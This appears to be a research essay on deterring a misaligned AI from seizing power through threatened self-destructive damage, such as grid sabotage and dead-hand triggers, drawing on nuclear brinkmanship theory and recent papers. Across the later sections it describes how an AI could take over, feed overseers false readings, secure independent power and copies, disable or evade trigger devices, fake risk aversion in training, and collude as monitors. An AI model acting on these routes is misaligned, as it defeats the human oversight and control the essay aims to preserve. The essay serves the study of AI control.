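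Only the first case has a workable range of risk, from 10% to 30%. In the others, any risk large enough to deter the AI is more than the humans would accept. The third case is a particular problem for self-destructive threats, because the more the humans depend on what they are putting at risk, the less risk they can accept.

Schelling derived equivalent limits and added two complications, one of which is timing. He imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up until a fatal crash is a real possibility and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The danger begins as soon as the car speeds up, but the hitchhiker can comply within seconds, so the driver bears only part of the risk he threatened.

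An AI might respond faster than any government could, which would help the humans. In the last case in the table, suppose the AI gave way when the humans had borne only half the total risk. The humans could then threaten a total risk of up to 67%, and anything between 40% and 67% would work.

The target may also never give way. It might misunderstand the threat, be unable to comply, or care less about the disaster than the threatener thinks. The humans would then run the risk and lose *H* anyway. In the first case in the table, if there is a 50% chance that the AI will hold out regardless, the most risk humans should accept falls from 30% to about 18%. If that chance is 75%, the limit falls to just below 10%, and no level of risk works.

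### Powell's models of brinkmanship

In these calculations, the humans choose a level of risk and the AI responds. The political scientist Robert Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) models a nuclear crisis in which both sides can raise the risk. At each move, a state can give way or push the risk higher, without full information about its opponent. The model gives a more precise meaning to a state's "critical risk", the highest risk it would run rather than give way. A state with a higher critical risk has more resolve.

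In the first case in the table, the AI's critical risk is 10% and the humans' is 30%. If both sides knew this, the AI would give way at once, because the humans would accept more risk than it would. But if the humans wrongly believed that the AI would accept a 40% risk, they might give up at 15%.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models a crisis in which each state is uncertain about the other's resolve. In the model, the more resolved state may lose, and greater resolve can make a state less likely to win. Reducing misperceptions can also make the crisis less stable. Humans therefore couldn't count on winning a standoff with an AI just because they were more resolved, and telling it exactly how much risk they would accept might not make the standoff more stable.

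Military strength played almost no part in the standard accounts. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) added it by assuming that a challenger that uses more force is more likely to win the local fight, but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to have more resolve. According to the Saltzman Institute's summary of a talk by Powell, it does so to keep the crisis stable enough that the defender can't outbid it by accepting more risk. If the two sides are unsure who has more resolve, the challenger may use a lot of force, and both may run a high risk of nuclear war.

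An AI could follow the same reasoning. If it expected humans to accept more risk than it would, it would have reason to take what it wants quietly and keep the grid running, since humans can more easily make an unstable crisis dangerous. This is another reason to expect an AI to take a little at a time.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The best-known test of the theory is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and imposed a naval blockade, which began on 24 October. Four days later Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw them.

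Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis as a contest in which both sides face a growing risk of catastrophe until one gives way. They argue that Kennedy could not have made a deliberate threat of nuclear war believable. The blockade was a small step by comparison, but he didn't fully control what might follow.

Both leaders lost control of events. The American navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, despite instructions to use gentler ones. On 27 October a Soviet commander in Cuba interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow had intended and shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The same day, American ships challenged a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

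In one account Dixit and colleagues relate, American aircraft dropped flares near the submarine to get better photographs. The captain thought he was under attack, ordered a dive and told his crew to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signalman had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov therefore saw the American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order.

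Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and others attribute to him a later estimate of between one in three and even. In the model by Dixit and colleagues, the risk of disaster rises from 1% on the first of thirteen days to 100% on the last, when American invasion plans would have gone ahead. This makes the chance of disaster over the whole crisis about 60%. They emphasise that the inputs are informed guesses, so this figure is rough. Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors thought the chance was at most 1%, but he later decided the higher estimates were right.

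Kennedy's estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that he chose a tolerable level of risk. By the *H*/*D* rule, running a one-in-three risk of nuclear war makes sense only if leaving the missiles in Cuba would be at least a third as bad as the war. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought at first that the missiles did not change the military balance at all. It seems more likely that the risk grew beyond what either leader meant to accept. Dixit and colleagues suggest that both sides may have underestimated the danger until the last two days.

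Barash objects to brinkmanship for a similar reason. He argues that it makes a threat believable by leaving to chance the outcome people most want to avoid, so brinkmanship may succeed and still make everyone less safe. Defenders of the theory can reply that a sensible threatener keeps the risk below *H*/*D*, but the Cuban crisis suggests that the threatener may not know the risk until it is too high.

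It is less clear how much the risk influenced Khrushchev. By 25 October, before the most dangerous incidents, the Soviet leadership had decided to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev then raised his demands, apparently in part because the Americans were not enforcing the blockade very aggressively. This fits the theory well, since he became bolder when the risk seemed lower.

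But Kennedy also promised Khrushchev not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev seems to have decided to back down before this offer reached him, so it can't be the whole explanation, but he already had reason to hope for the promise not to invade. The crisis is decent evidence that a shared risk can put pressure on an opponent, and weaker evidence that it works when the opponent has no acceptable way out.

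### Anger, panic and self-control

Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that accidents can't fully explain why a risk of nuclear war would frighten anyone. A collision at sea may kill sailors, but it doesn't start a nuclear war unless a leader responds by launching one. They suggest replacing Schelling's slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down and can choose whether to climb back up. Leaders who were always calm and rational would climb back up, so the drop would frighten nobody.

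Pauly and McDermott think the missing element of chance comes partly from the leaders. An accident is dangerous because a frightened or humiliated leader may respond badly to it. He may also mistake a false alarm for an attack, or have subordinates who act without him. During the 1973 Middle East war, the Soviet ambassador told Kissinger that leaders in Moscow were so angry that they wanted to send troops. Neither side in a crisis can be sure how the other's leaders will behave when angry, and leaders may not be sure how they will behave themselves.

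If this is right, a leader can keep full authority over his weapons and still pose a believable risk. But emotion is hard to exploit on purpose. In 1969 Richard Nixon sent 18 bombers with nuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace to make the North Vietnamese think he might do anything to end the war. A senior Vietnamese diplomat later recalled that the North Vietnamese had seen through the act, because American troops were already withdrawing and Nixon's "big stick" was shrinking. A leader who really has lost his self-control has a different problem, because the target may expect him to attack even if it complies.

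Pauly and McDermott rely largely on historical examples and on psychological research from other settings, and they caution that their argument may not apply outside nuclear crises. An important difference for a threat to the economy is that a power grid can collapse without anyone deciding that it should, whereas nuclear war requires somebody to decide to launch.

### Risking a blackout

When a power line fails, its current shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees after a fault had silenced the alarms in a control room. Within hours, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Grid operators try to prevent such blackouts by keeping enough spare capacity that no single failure will spread.

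Humans could raise the risk of a large blackout in steps by running a grid with less spare capacity. They could shut one power station, then another, or cut some of the links between regions. No single step would make a blackout certain. This threat is much easier to believe than a threat to blow up the grid, because the power would stay on most days.

The humans would also have to be able to reverse the process. Dixit and colleagues point out that a target gains nothing by complying unless the threatener can then reduce the risk quickly. Humans might restart a switched-off power station within hours or days, but they could not restore a wrecked one that fast, so an AI that gave way would still face much of the danger.

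The humans' ability to stop also makes it easier for the AI to wait. Suppose the humans create a 1% daily risk of collapse, and the AI will give way only if it expects the total risk to exceed 10%. To give way, it must expect the humans to continue for at least 11 days. If it thinks voters will force the government to restore the spare capacity within a week, it will expect a total risk of at most about 7% and hold out.

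Humans might prefer an arrangement that creates no risk until the AI acts. For example, engineers could agree to leave the control rooms if an AI seized a grid company. With too few staff, the grid would be more likely to fail, though the engineers wouldn't be choosing a blackout. Schelling similarly described American forces in Europe as a series of trip-wires, each connected to a chance of all-out war. But an AI capable of running the grid could replace the engineers, which would weaken the threat.

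Other networks seem less suitable. Vermeer's study of a global internet shutdown suggests that much of the traffic would take other routes, so cutting connections one at a time would probably slow the network for everyone without creating much risk of sudden collapse. A banking panic is closer to what Schelling had in mind, because it spreads through fear and no government fully controls it. But an AI that had started taking what it wanted would need banks less, so a panic might mostly hurt humans.

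### When the AI understands the risk better

All this assumes that the AI faces roughly the same uncertainty as the humans. Pauly and McDermott mention that one climber might know the cliff better than the other, including which rocks are loose. An AI with a detailed model of the grid could have this advantage.

The AI might know that the risk is smaller than humans think. Suppose engineers believe they have created a 20% risk of collapse, but the AI correctly calculates that it is only 2%. If the AI's critical risk, the level at which it would give way, is 10%, it will hold out. If the engineers' estimates stayed ten times too high, the AI would give way only when they thought collapse was certain, and they would have backed down long before then.

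The AI might also be able to predict when a collapse would happen. Suppose one week in five is dangerous because hot weather coincides with repairs. Engineers who can't tell which weeks are dangerous see a 20% risk every week. An AI that can tell will ignore the threat except in the dangerous week. Even then, it may be able to prevent the collapse by rerouting power instead of giving anything back.

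With access to the control systems, the AI could influence the risk as well as predict it. It could install generators at its own data centres, so that it no longer shared the risk, and then let the rest of the grid fail. It could also send the engineers false readings that exaggerated the danger. In Powell's terms, it would be bidding against opponents while controlling how much risk they believed each bid carried.

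Humans could try to use a source of chance that the AI couldn't predict, such as radioactive decay in a sealed box wired to the circuit breakers. This would be a version of Schelling's roulette wheel, with the same problems of proof. Humans might instead rely on the chance that people will lose their tempers, which may be harder to model than power lines, though the AI could try to keep people calm.

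The AI's better knowledge could sometimes help the humans. If they had underestimated the danger, as the leaders in the Cuban crisis may have done, the AI might notice first and have a reason to stop the collapse. But this might not help them get anything back if the AI could make the grid safe without their cooperation.

Several AIs acting together might find the risk harder to predict or control, because each would also have to predict the others. The blockade in the Cuban crisis was dangerous in large part because neither government was a single actor. But a group may find it harder to comply. If humans demanded that five AIs all stop, and each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, there would be only a 59% chance that all five stopped. In the first case in the table, this would reduce the highest risk worth running from 30% to about 20%.

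## How much an AI would lose if the threat were carried out

The calculations so far have assumed a figure for the AI's loss, and whether a threat works depends heavily on that figure. When humans and an AI share a risk of disaster, a threat that works on an AI with 90 units to lose may be useless against one with only 10. Humans could easily overestimate the AI's loss, because they can picture the damage they would do to a power grid but may have little idea how much of it would harm anything the AI values.

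### Damage done and value lost

An AI's loss depends mostly on how hard it would be to replace whatever humans destroy. Suppose blowing up a country's grid would destroy 80% of its people's income. An AI that does only 5% of its computing there would lose at most 5% of its output, and less if it could move the work abroad. But if a single factory made a part that every new data centre needs, destroying it might cost humans 1% of their income and halt the AI's growth for years.

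Goldstein suggests that AI systems may not care much about territory or physical resources, and may fight over information or control of the internet instead. He also says biological and chemical weapons may not harm them. Governments are used to threatening people, cities and land, so their experience may be a poor guide to what an AI would mind losing.

### Mohseni's condition for human leverage

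Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how large the loss would have to be for an AI that cares nothing for humans to leave them as well off as they were before AI existed. In his model, humans have two kinds of leverage. The AI may depend on things humans supply, such as labour and chips, and humans may be able to impose a loss on it if bargaining fails.

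The two sides divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are for humans. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, which gave them a payoff of about 0.63. AI raises *s*, so they can now reach the same payoff with a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources 20 times as productive, humans need 5% of them.

Let *D* be the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation. Let *T* be the loss humans can inflict, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. The AI will leave humans the share they need only if *D* + *T* is greater than 1/*s*. Once the AI is fully independent, *D* is zero. It would then lose only *T* by refusing a deal, so it will never give up a share larger than *T*.

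The table shows how this works with invented figures.

| Situation | Share humans need (1/*s*) | AI's dependence (*D*) | Cost humans can impose (*T*) | Is the leverage large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI still needs human workers | 20% | 30% | 10% | Yes |
| AI is independent | 5% | 0 | 10% | Yes |
| AI's potential output grows tenfold | 5% | 0 | 1% | No |
| Human productivity also grows tenfold | 0.5% | 0 | 1% | Yes |

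In the third row, humans can still destroy as much as before, but the AI could produce ten times as much, so the same explosion would destroy a tenth as large a share of that output. The last row is somewhat more hopeful, because humans who get more out of each unit need fewer units. But Mohseni notes that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point.

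Enough leverage makes an acceptable deal possible but doesn't guarantee that humans get it. Mohseni uses a standard bargaining rule, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. With the independent AI, a threatened loss of 10% and equal bargaining power, the rule gives humans 7.2% of the resources if they would lose nothing in a breakdown. If they would lose nine-tenths of their pre-AI payoff, they get only 4.2%, less than the 5% they need. To reach 5%, they would have to threaten a loss of about 13%. A self-destructive threat therefore has to be larger than one that spares the threatener, because the humans' own losses weaken their bargaining position.

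The model also assumes that humans will carry out the threat, so the AI automatically loses *T* whenever bargaining fails. If the AI thinks there is only a 40% chance that humans would carry out a threat worth 10%, it should treat the threat as worth 4%, which is again too little.

Mohseni sets *T* to zero in most of his results because he assumes it will shrink relative to the AI's output. He adds that a relationship based only on threats is not mutualism, since the AI would do better without humans. Such an AI would always have a reason to look for ways to disable the explosives.

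He also shows that if an AI can buy something it needs from any of several identical groups of people, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would with no deal. Similarly, a government that wires its own grid for destruction has little leverage over an AI that can move its work to a neighbour's grid, so the governments would probably have to make the threat together.

### Copies that survive

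An AI could keep copies of itself where humans can't reach them, but how much this protects it depends on its goals. An AI whose main goal is to go on existing could store its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a shielded vault and lose almost nothing when the grid fails. But if its goal is to build things, a copy in a vault is no use until somebody restores the power.

How much an AI would lose also depends on whether its copies care about one another. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill's *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), which is about paying AIs to cooperate, discusses a range from copies that value resources going to any other copy as much as their own to copies that care only about what they get themselves.

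Suppose 1,000 copies are running and 100 of them use the threatened grid. If the copies care equally about each other, they would all see the threat as a loss of about a tenth. If each cares only about itself, the 100 on the grid would lose everything and the other 900 would lose nothing, and the copies planning the seizure may well be among the 900.

Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every copy, which is cheap and works in either case. Humans can't threaten every copy, because they can't threaten one whose location they don't know.

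### Patience

An AI that plans far ahead may regard even an enormous setback as a short delay. If it expects to use the world's resources for a million years and values each year equally, it would lose 0.005% of the value it expected from a 50-year delay.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much an AI would have to lose by taking over before it decided against doing so. In his model, the AI earns the same reward at every step, and humans might permanently shut it down at any step. It can instead seize control, which always succeeds and prevents any later shutdown, but causes the AI a one-time loss.

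If each step is a year, the results look like this:

| Value of next year's reward compared with this year's | Yearly chance of shutdown | Highest cost the AI would accept, in years of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 49 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.7 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 8 |

Saklakov gives the first two cases, and the third follows from his formula. A wrecked economy would leave the AI without reward for a number of years, and the AI gives later years less weight. The AI in the first row would therefore put up with about 67 years without reward, and the one in the second row with only about five. Few kinds of damage to a power grid would last 67 years, especially if the AI was good at repairing it. Less damage would be enough to deter the AI if its takeover might fail, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

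The third row shows that if the AI's yearly chance of shutdown falls from 1% to 0.1%, a stoppage of a little over eight years, rather than 67, is enough to deter it. A believable promise not to shut the AI down could therefore strengthen deterrence more than a large amount of extra explosive would.

A patient AI may still fear delay if humans or a rival AI could get ahead of it during the blackout, because it might then never control the resources.

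### Goals that can be satisfied

Some goals require only limited resources. Suppose an AI needs 2% of the world's electricity to finish a research project and has no use for more. If humans destroyed 70% of the world's generating capacity, the AI could still take what it needs from the remaining 30%. The threat would deter it only if the destruction would leave less than 2% of current capacity.

But such an AI would also have little reason to seize anything, because it could probably buy 2%. Mohseni accepts that an AI able to get what it wants without taking anything from humans could leave them alone. However, it might take much more than 2% to be very sure that humans couldn't later cut it off from its share.

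An AI whose goal has no limit loses something whenever humans destroy a power station, but it also has the most to gain by taking over all the others. Mohseni assumes such goals when he argues that an AI would eventually need almost perfect alignment to leave humans as well off as before, though he acknowledges that this assumption could be false.

### Attitude to risk

How reliable the threat has to be depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Forethought points out that if a risk-neutral AI saw a 50% chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half of everything to keep it from trying. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last.

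The main example is an AI that assigns a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01*w*) to having *w* dollars. Its utility never reaches 1, however rich it becomes. It would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of owning the universe.

Suppose this AI can get $400 in all from honest trade, which gives it a utility of 0.982 under the same formula. If it seizes the grid and gets away with it, its utility is almost exactly 1. If humans respond by destroying everything it has, its utility is 0. A chance of ruin above 1.8% would therefore deter it. A risk-neutral AI that stood to multiply its wealth a hundredfold would be deterred only by a chance above 99%.

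A threat that humans would probably not carry out could therefore still deter a risk-averse AI, but only if it put the AI's last few hundred dollars at risk. If humans destroyed nearly all the world's industry but left the AI with $400 worth of working computers, it would be no worse off than if it had traded honestly, so it might as well take the gamble. Shrinking the prize barely affects an AI like this, so it is especially important whether the AI would have surviving copies or hidden savings.

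Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI that is nearly certain of success will rebel however cautious it is. An AI that was sure it had disarmed the explosives would be in that position. Too much caution is also a problem. In another of their examples, an overly risk-averse AI steals $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. Humans would then face repeated petty thefts that could never justify wrecking the grid.

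Researchers have begun testing whether they can train models to be risk-averse. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then offering it hypothetical gambles with astronomically large prizes. The model chose the safer option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods.

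In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always given it. After training, two Gemma models behaved almost exactly as they had when given the description, while two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious in some tests, turning down gambles that the intended character would have accepted.

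All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. This might make an AI easier to deter, because in Saklakov's model an impatient AI will accept much less damage. But a questionnaire answer is weak evidence of how an AI would treat a real chance to take over a power grid. The gambles in both studies were also hypothetical, and they involved money rather than the threat of destruction. Thornley and MacAskill also worry that an ambitious AI might pretend to be risk-averse until its training was over.

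### When some AIs have more to lose than others

If several AIs might seize the grid together, humans have to consider what each would lose. Suppose three AIs would each gain 30 units from a successful seizure but rely on the public grid to different degrees.

| AI | Its result if humans wreck the grid | Chance of wrecking needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs entirely on the public grid | −90 | Above 25% |
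| Gets half its power elsewhere | −40 | Above 43% |
| Has its own power stations and chip factory | +20 | No chance is high enough |

The third AI would gain from a wrecked grid because its competitors would go out of business. If all three think humans are 50% likely to respond to a seizure by wrecking the grid, only the third goes ahead. It might even seize something it didn't want so that humans would ruin the other two.

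The AIs that most need the public grid have the most reason to police the third AI. If the third AI acts alone, the first faces an expected loss of 45, so the first should be willing to give up almost that much to prevent the seizure. It could warn the humans, refuse to sell the third AI computing power or attack it directly. But the first AI would have to discover the plan in time, and the third would have a strong reason to hide it.

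Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with nothing to lose from a takeover attempt could destabilise a whole group of AIs, because the others and the humans would have to react. He doesn't prove this, and it could be false if the others are strong enough to contain that AI. They would have less reason to contain it if they were copies of the same model and shared its goals. Mohseni notes that such copies may bargain as a single party.

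He also models how AIs change as people copy and replace them. Variants that keep more resources spread faster, so a variant that leaves nothing for humans has an advantage over one that leaves them 5%. That variant stops spreading only if the expected penalty for leaving nothing is at least 5% of its resources. If monitors catch 20% of offenders and take 40% of what they have, the expected penalty is 8%, so the offenders die out.

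If the monitors are AIs from the same population, some of them will also be offenders, and those monitors won't report other offenders. With these figures, the offenders take over once they make up more than 37.5% of the population.

These penalties work because they fall on the offenders. Wrecking the grid would harm every AI that used it, whether or not it had offended, and would do the least harm to AIs that had prepared by building their own power supplies. The AIs still running afterwards would tend to be those that needed humans least, so they would be the hardest to threaten again. Even before the threat was carried out, an AI that took it seriously would have a reason to become independent, which would reduce the humans' other source of leverage.

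### Whether a rogue AI is beyond deterrence

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that it makes sense to threaten a powerful rogue AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they argue that deterrence requires an adversary that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing or energy, they expect economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force to lose their effect. They write that such an AI "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation".

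The usual reply, as Goldstein points out, is that more power and resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. An AI that loses half its power stations is set back whether it wants to cure diseases or make paperclips. Thompson similarly argues in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* that even a misaligned superintelligence responds to incentives.

The Los Alamos claim about how an AI would think is the weaker part of the case. To secure its own energy supply while people tried to stop it, an AI would have to be good at noticing dangers and weighing costs. If it still ignored a human threat, that would probably be because it had judged the threat empty or too small.

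Their point about independent computing and energy is much stronger. If an AI had both, Mohseni's *D* and *T* would be close to zero. The reply about resources shows only that the AI would lose something, and a loss deters an AI only if it outweighs what the AI expects to gain. Losing 3% of its output would be a setback, but an AI that could double its output by taking over would be foolish to hold back because of it.

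The disagreement is partly about timing. An AI that still rents its computers and buys its electricity from the public grid has a lot to lose, even if its successors may not. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on humans for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. He also thinks humans should preserve their ability to harm an AI's interests, since this is the only leverage they will have once the AI stops depending on them.

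Humans would have to keep adding to the threat to keep the same share of an AI's output at risk. If an independent AI's potential output doubled every year and humans rigged nothing new, a threat that initially covered 10% of that output would cover 5% after one year and little more than 1% after three. Humans would have to put explosives in new power stations and factories as fast as the AI built them, which they could do only if the AI gave them access.

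## Whether the device would survive and fire correctly

Even an AI with a lot to lose can ignore a threat if it expects to disable the device first. The device also has to fire when an AI takes over and at no other time. Kahn's machine only had to count nuclear explosions, but an AI takeover might involve no explosions or deaths and have no clear starting point.

### Proposals from online forums

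The most direct proposals for a dead hand against AI are short, informal posts on online forums, and none includes an engineering design.

One post suggests a "stochastic dead man's switch". A dead man's switch acts when a person stops sending a signal, like the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. Before any superintelligent AI existed, randomly chosen people would have switches implanted. If they died in a way that was unlikely in normal life but likely in an AI takeover, the switches would set off nuclear bombs, electromagnetic pulse devices or anything else that would cause havoc. An AI that didn't know who carried the switches would have to keep everybody alive.

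The post argues that looking after people would take very few of the AI's resources compared with sending probes across space, so the threatened damage would only have to exceed the resources spent on looking after them. This is sensible, because the less an AI gains by killing humans, the smaller the threat needed to stop it.

Another post proposes stationing a few astronauts on an asteroid, with no regular contact with Earth. If they saw Earth's lights go out, they would launch "gray goo", hypothetical machines that copy themselves endlessly, at the planet to keep the AI from achieving its goal. The distance would make the crew hard to attack or persuade. But a commenter replied that the AI could notice the trigger, keep the lights on and surround them with paperclips. Another commenter thought an AI that could threaten all of humanity could probably defeat the crew too. The proposer suggested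 building ten different mechanisms, and the commenter answered that they might go off by accident.

The device proposed in a third post would destroy an object that humans had deliberately trained the AI to value, such as a painting on the moon. This would spare the Earth, but humans would need to control at least one of the AI's goals. Several people would hold switches, and the device would fire if enough of them suspected a takeover. One weakness acknowledged in the post is that an AI might kidnap these people and keep them alive in comas while it killed everyone else.

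City lights and heartbeats are only proxies for whether humans are still in charge, which is what the proposers care about. An AI that knows which proxy the device monitors can preserve it and do as it likes with everything else.

The implanted switches would also have to allow for ordinary deaths. Out of 1,000 randomly chosen people, about eight die in a normal year, so the device could not fire whenever one of them died. Suppose it fired only if 100 died within a week. An AI that killed 5% of the original population every week would kill about 50 carriers a week, so it could kill everyone in 20 weeks without setting off the device. The device also would not fire if an AI stole everything but killed nobody.

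### Choosing a trigger

A trigger for expropriation would have to respond to a takeover that might be gradual, disputed or hidden, while ignoring accidents, ordinary cyberattacks and wars between humans. Every obvious signal can miss a real takeover and can also cause a false alarm.

| Signal that sets off the device | A takeover it would miss | Something else that might set it off |
|---|---|---|
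| The lights go out | The AI keeps the power on | A storm or a war |
| Many people die at once | The AI takes property by fraud | A pandemic |
| Officials stop checking in | The AI threatens or impersonates them | A coup, or a broken communications link |
| Someone changes the grid's control software without permission | The AI tricks a manager into giving permission | An ordinary criminal hack |
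| An AI acquires a grid company | The AI buys it through human agents | A lawful investment |

A takeover might not include any event that a sensor could detect. In the discussion of the forum post *Humanity vs AGI Will Never Look Like Humanity vs AGI*, one participant imagines a world in which growth accelerates and everything seems to go well, but within a few decades AI systems control most of the wealth. Another expects this to look like ordinary cultural drift, decentralised and outside any individual's control, rather than something mysterious or a big conspiracy. A device that waited for an attack would never fire in such a world, and it isn't clear that it should.

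People could also disagree about whether a takeover had happened. Suppose a government hires an AI to run the national grid, and the opposition says the AI blackmailed the minister who signed the contract. A court might need two years to decide whether that is true. An automatic device would have to settle the matter immediately, using a definition written before the dispute began.

Deterrence between states over AI has some of the same problems. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists unclear red lines, limited visibility and difficult attribution among the reasons to doubt that threats to sabotage AI development would deter as effectively as nuclear weapons do. But when a government suspects a rival, it can investigate and negotiate before it acts.

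Even an accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms, because takeovers are rare and events that resemble them are common. Suppose 50 incidents a year look somewhat like an AI takeover, and the detector mistakes 1% of them for real ones. It would have about a 40% chance of firing by mistake each year. If a real attempt happened once every 50 years, and the detector caught 99% of them, any firing would be about 25 times as likely to be a mistake as a response to a takeover. To keep the yearly risk of a mistake below 1.5%, the highest limit in the earlier calculation about false triggers, the detector could misjudge no more than about one in 3,300 of these incidents.

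Humans could make the trigger more reliable by having it detect something simpler. Patell and Guest compare a weapon that must determine whether its owner has been attacked with one that stops working outside a permitted area. The second weapon only has to detect its own location, which is easier to check and harder to fake. A device could similarly guard one vault or control room instead of the whole economy. It would make fewer errors, but it would deter the AI only from taking that vault or room.

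Patell and Guest also point out that rivals negotiating the conditions for a lock on weapons each have a reason to argue for conditions they secretly know how to fake. Humans who used AI systems to help design a trigger would face a similar risk, because a misaligned AI could recommend a definition of takeover that sounded strict but left out the method it planned to use.

### An attack with no known culprit

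A RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency offers some evidence of how officials might react to an ambiguous attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 players, including 17 current or former American officials, acted as the president's senior national-security advisers.

At the start of each run, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible.

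The players wanted different responses depending on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to start working with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response. They also wanted a way to tell whether an attack by an AI was deliberate or accidental.

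In the second half, set a week later, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories. The organisers had deliberately made the opening ambiguous, and the players never had to identify the attacker themselves, so the exercise provides little evidence of how often real investigators would fail. It is better evidence of how much depends on knowing who attacked, and of how long a government might have to wait to find out.

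An automatic device would have had to fire or not fire during that first week. If it had fired and China was the culprit, the United States would have wrecked its own power grid at the start of a possible war. The players looked for steps that, unlike wrecking the grid, would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

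They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. With these backups, carrying out a threat against the grid would harm people less, so the threat would be more believable, as long as the AI couldn't use the backups too.

Identifying which AI is responsible for an attack may get harder. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one AI model used the progress a different model had already made in breaking into a system. If that happened in a real attack, the AI that ended up in control might not be the one that broke in, and a device designed to punish a particular AI could punish the wrong one.

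### Showing the device without exposing it

An AI has to know enough about the device to believe it would work, but that knowledge may help it disable the device. States face the same conflict with some military secrets.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) distinguishes ordinary weapons from clandestine ones. A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a secret method of disabling missiles may stop working as soon as the enemy knows which weakness to repair. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

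A state that hides such a capability deters nobody with it. If the state announces the capability without proof, the enemy may not believe it, and if the state demonstrates the capability, it risks losing it. Green and Long suggest that deception can sometimes avoid this choice. In the 1980s the Americans apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to detect the aircraft.

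Partial disclosure could help humans too. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI will hold back if it estimates at least a 40% chance that the device will destroy the grid. The numbers below are the AI's estimates.

| What humans disclose | Chance the device exists | Chance it survives the AI's attempt to disable it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| That it exists, with some proof | 75% | 70% | 53% |
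| The full design | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Only the middle option works here, but the useful range could be narrow, and humans would have to find it without knowing how the AI would use each detail. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the enemy can develop countermeasures. Humans might be able to build spare devices, but they could hardly count on a capable AI to be slow to develop countermeasures.

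The best solution would be a device that remained hard to disable even if the AI knew the design. Missile submarines come close, because everyone knows they exist but an enemy can't easily find them. The random implant scheme uses the same idea, since it would be public and only the carriers' names would be secret. That is probably its best feature, though humans would have to keep those names from an AI that might have access to hospital records.

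An AI that had disabled the device would also have a reason to keep quiet about it. Lawfare's *Digital Strangelove* explains that states hide their means of disabling an enemy's weapons so that the enemy won't repair the weakness. This secrecy is dangerous in a crisis, because humans who didn't know that their device was disabled might stand firm and expect the AI to back down, while the AI knew that the device wouldn't work. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that cyber operations against nuclear weapons or their command systems can undermine deterrence and make war more likely.

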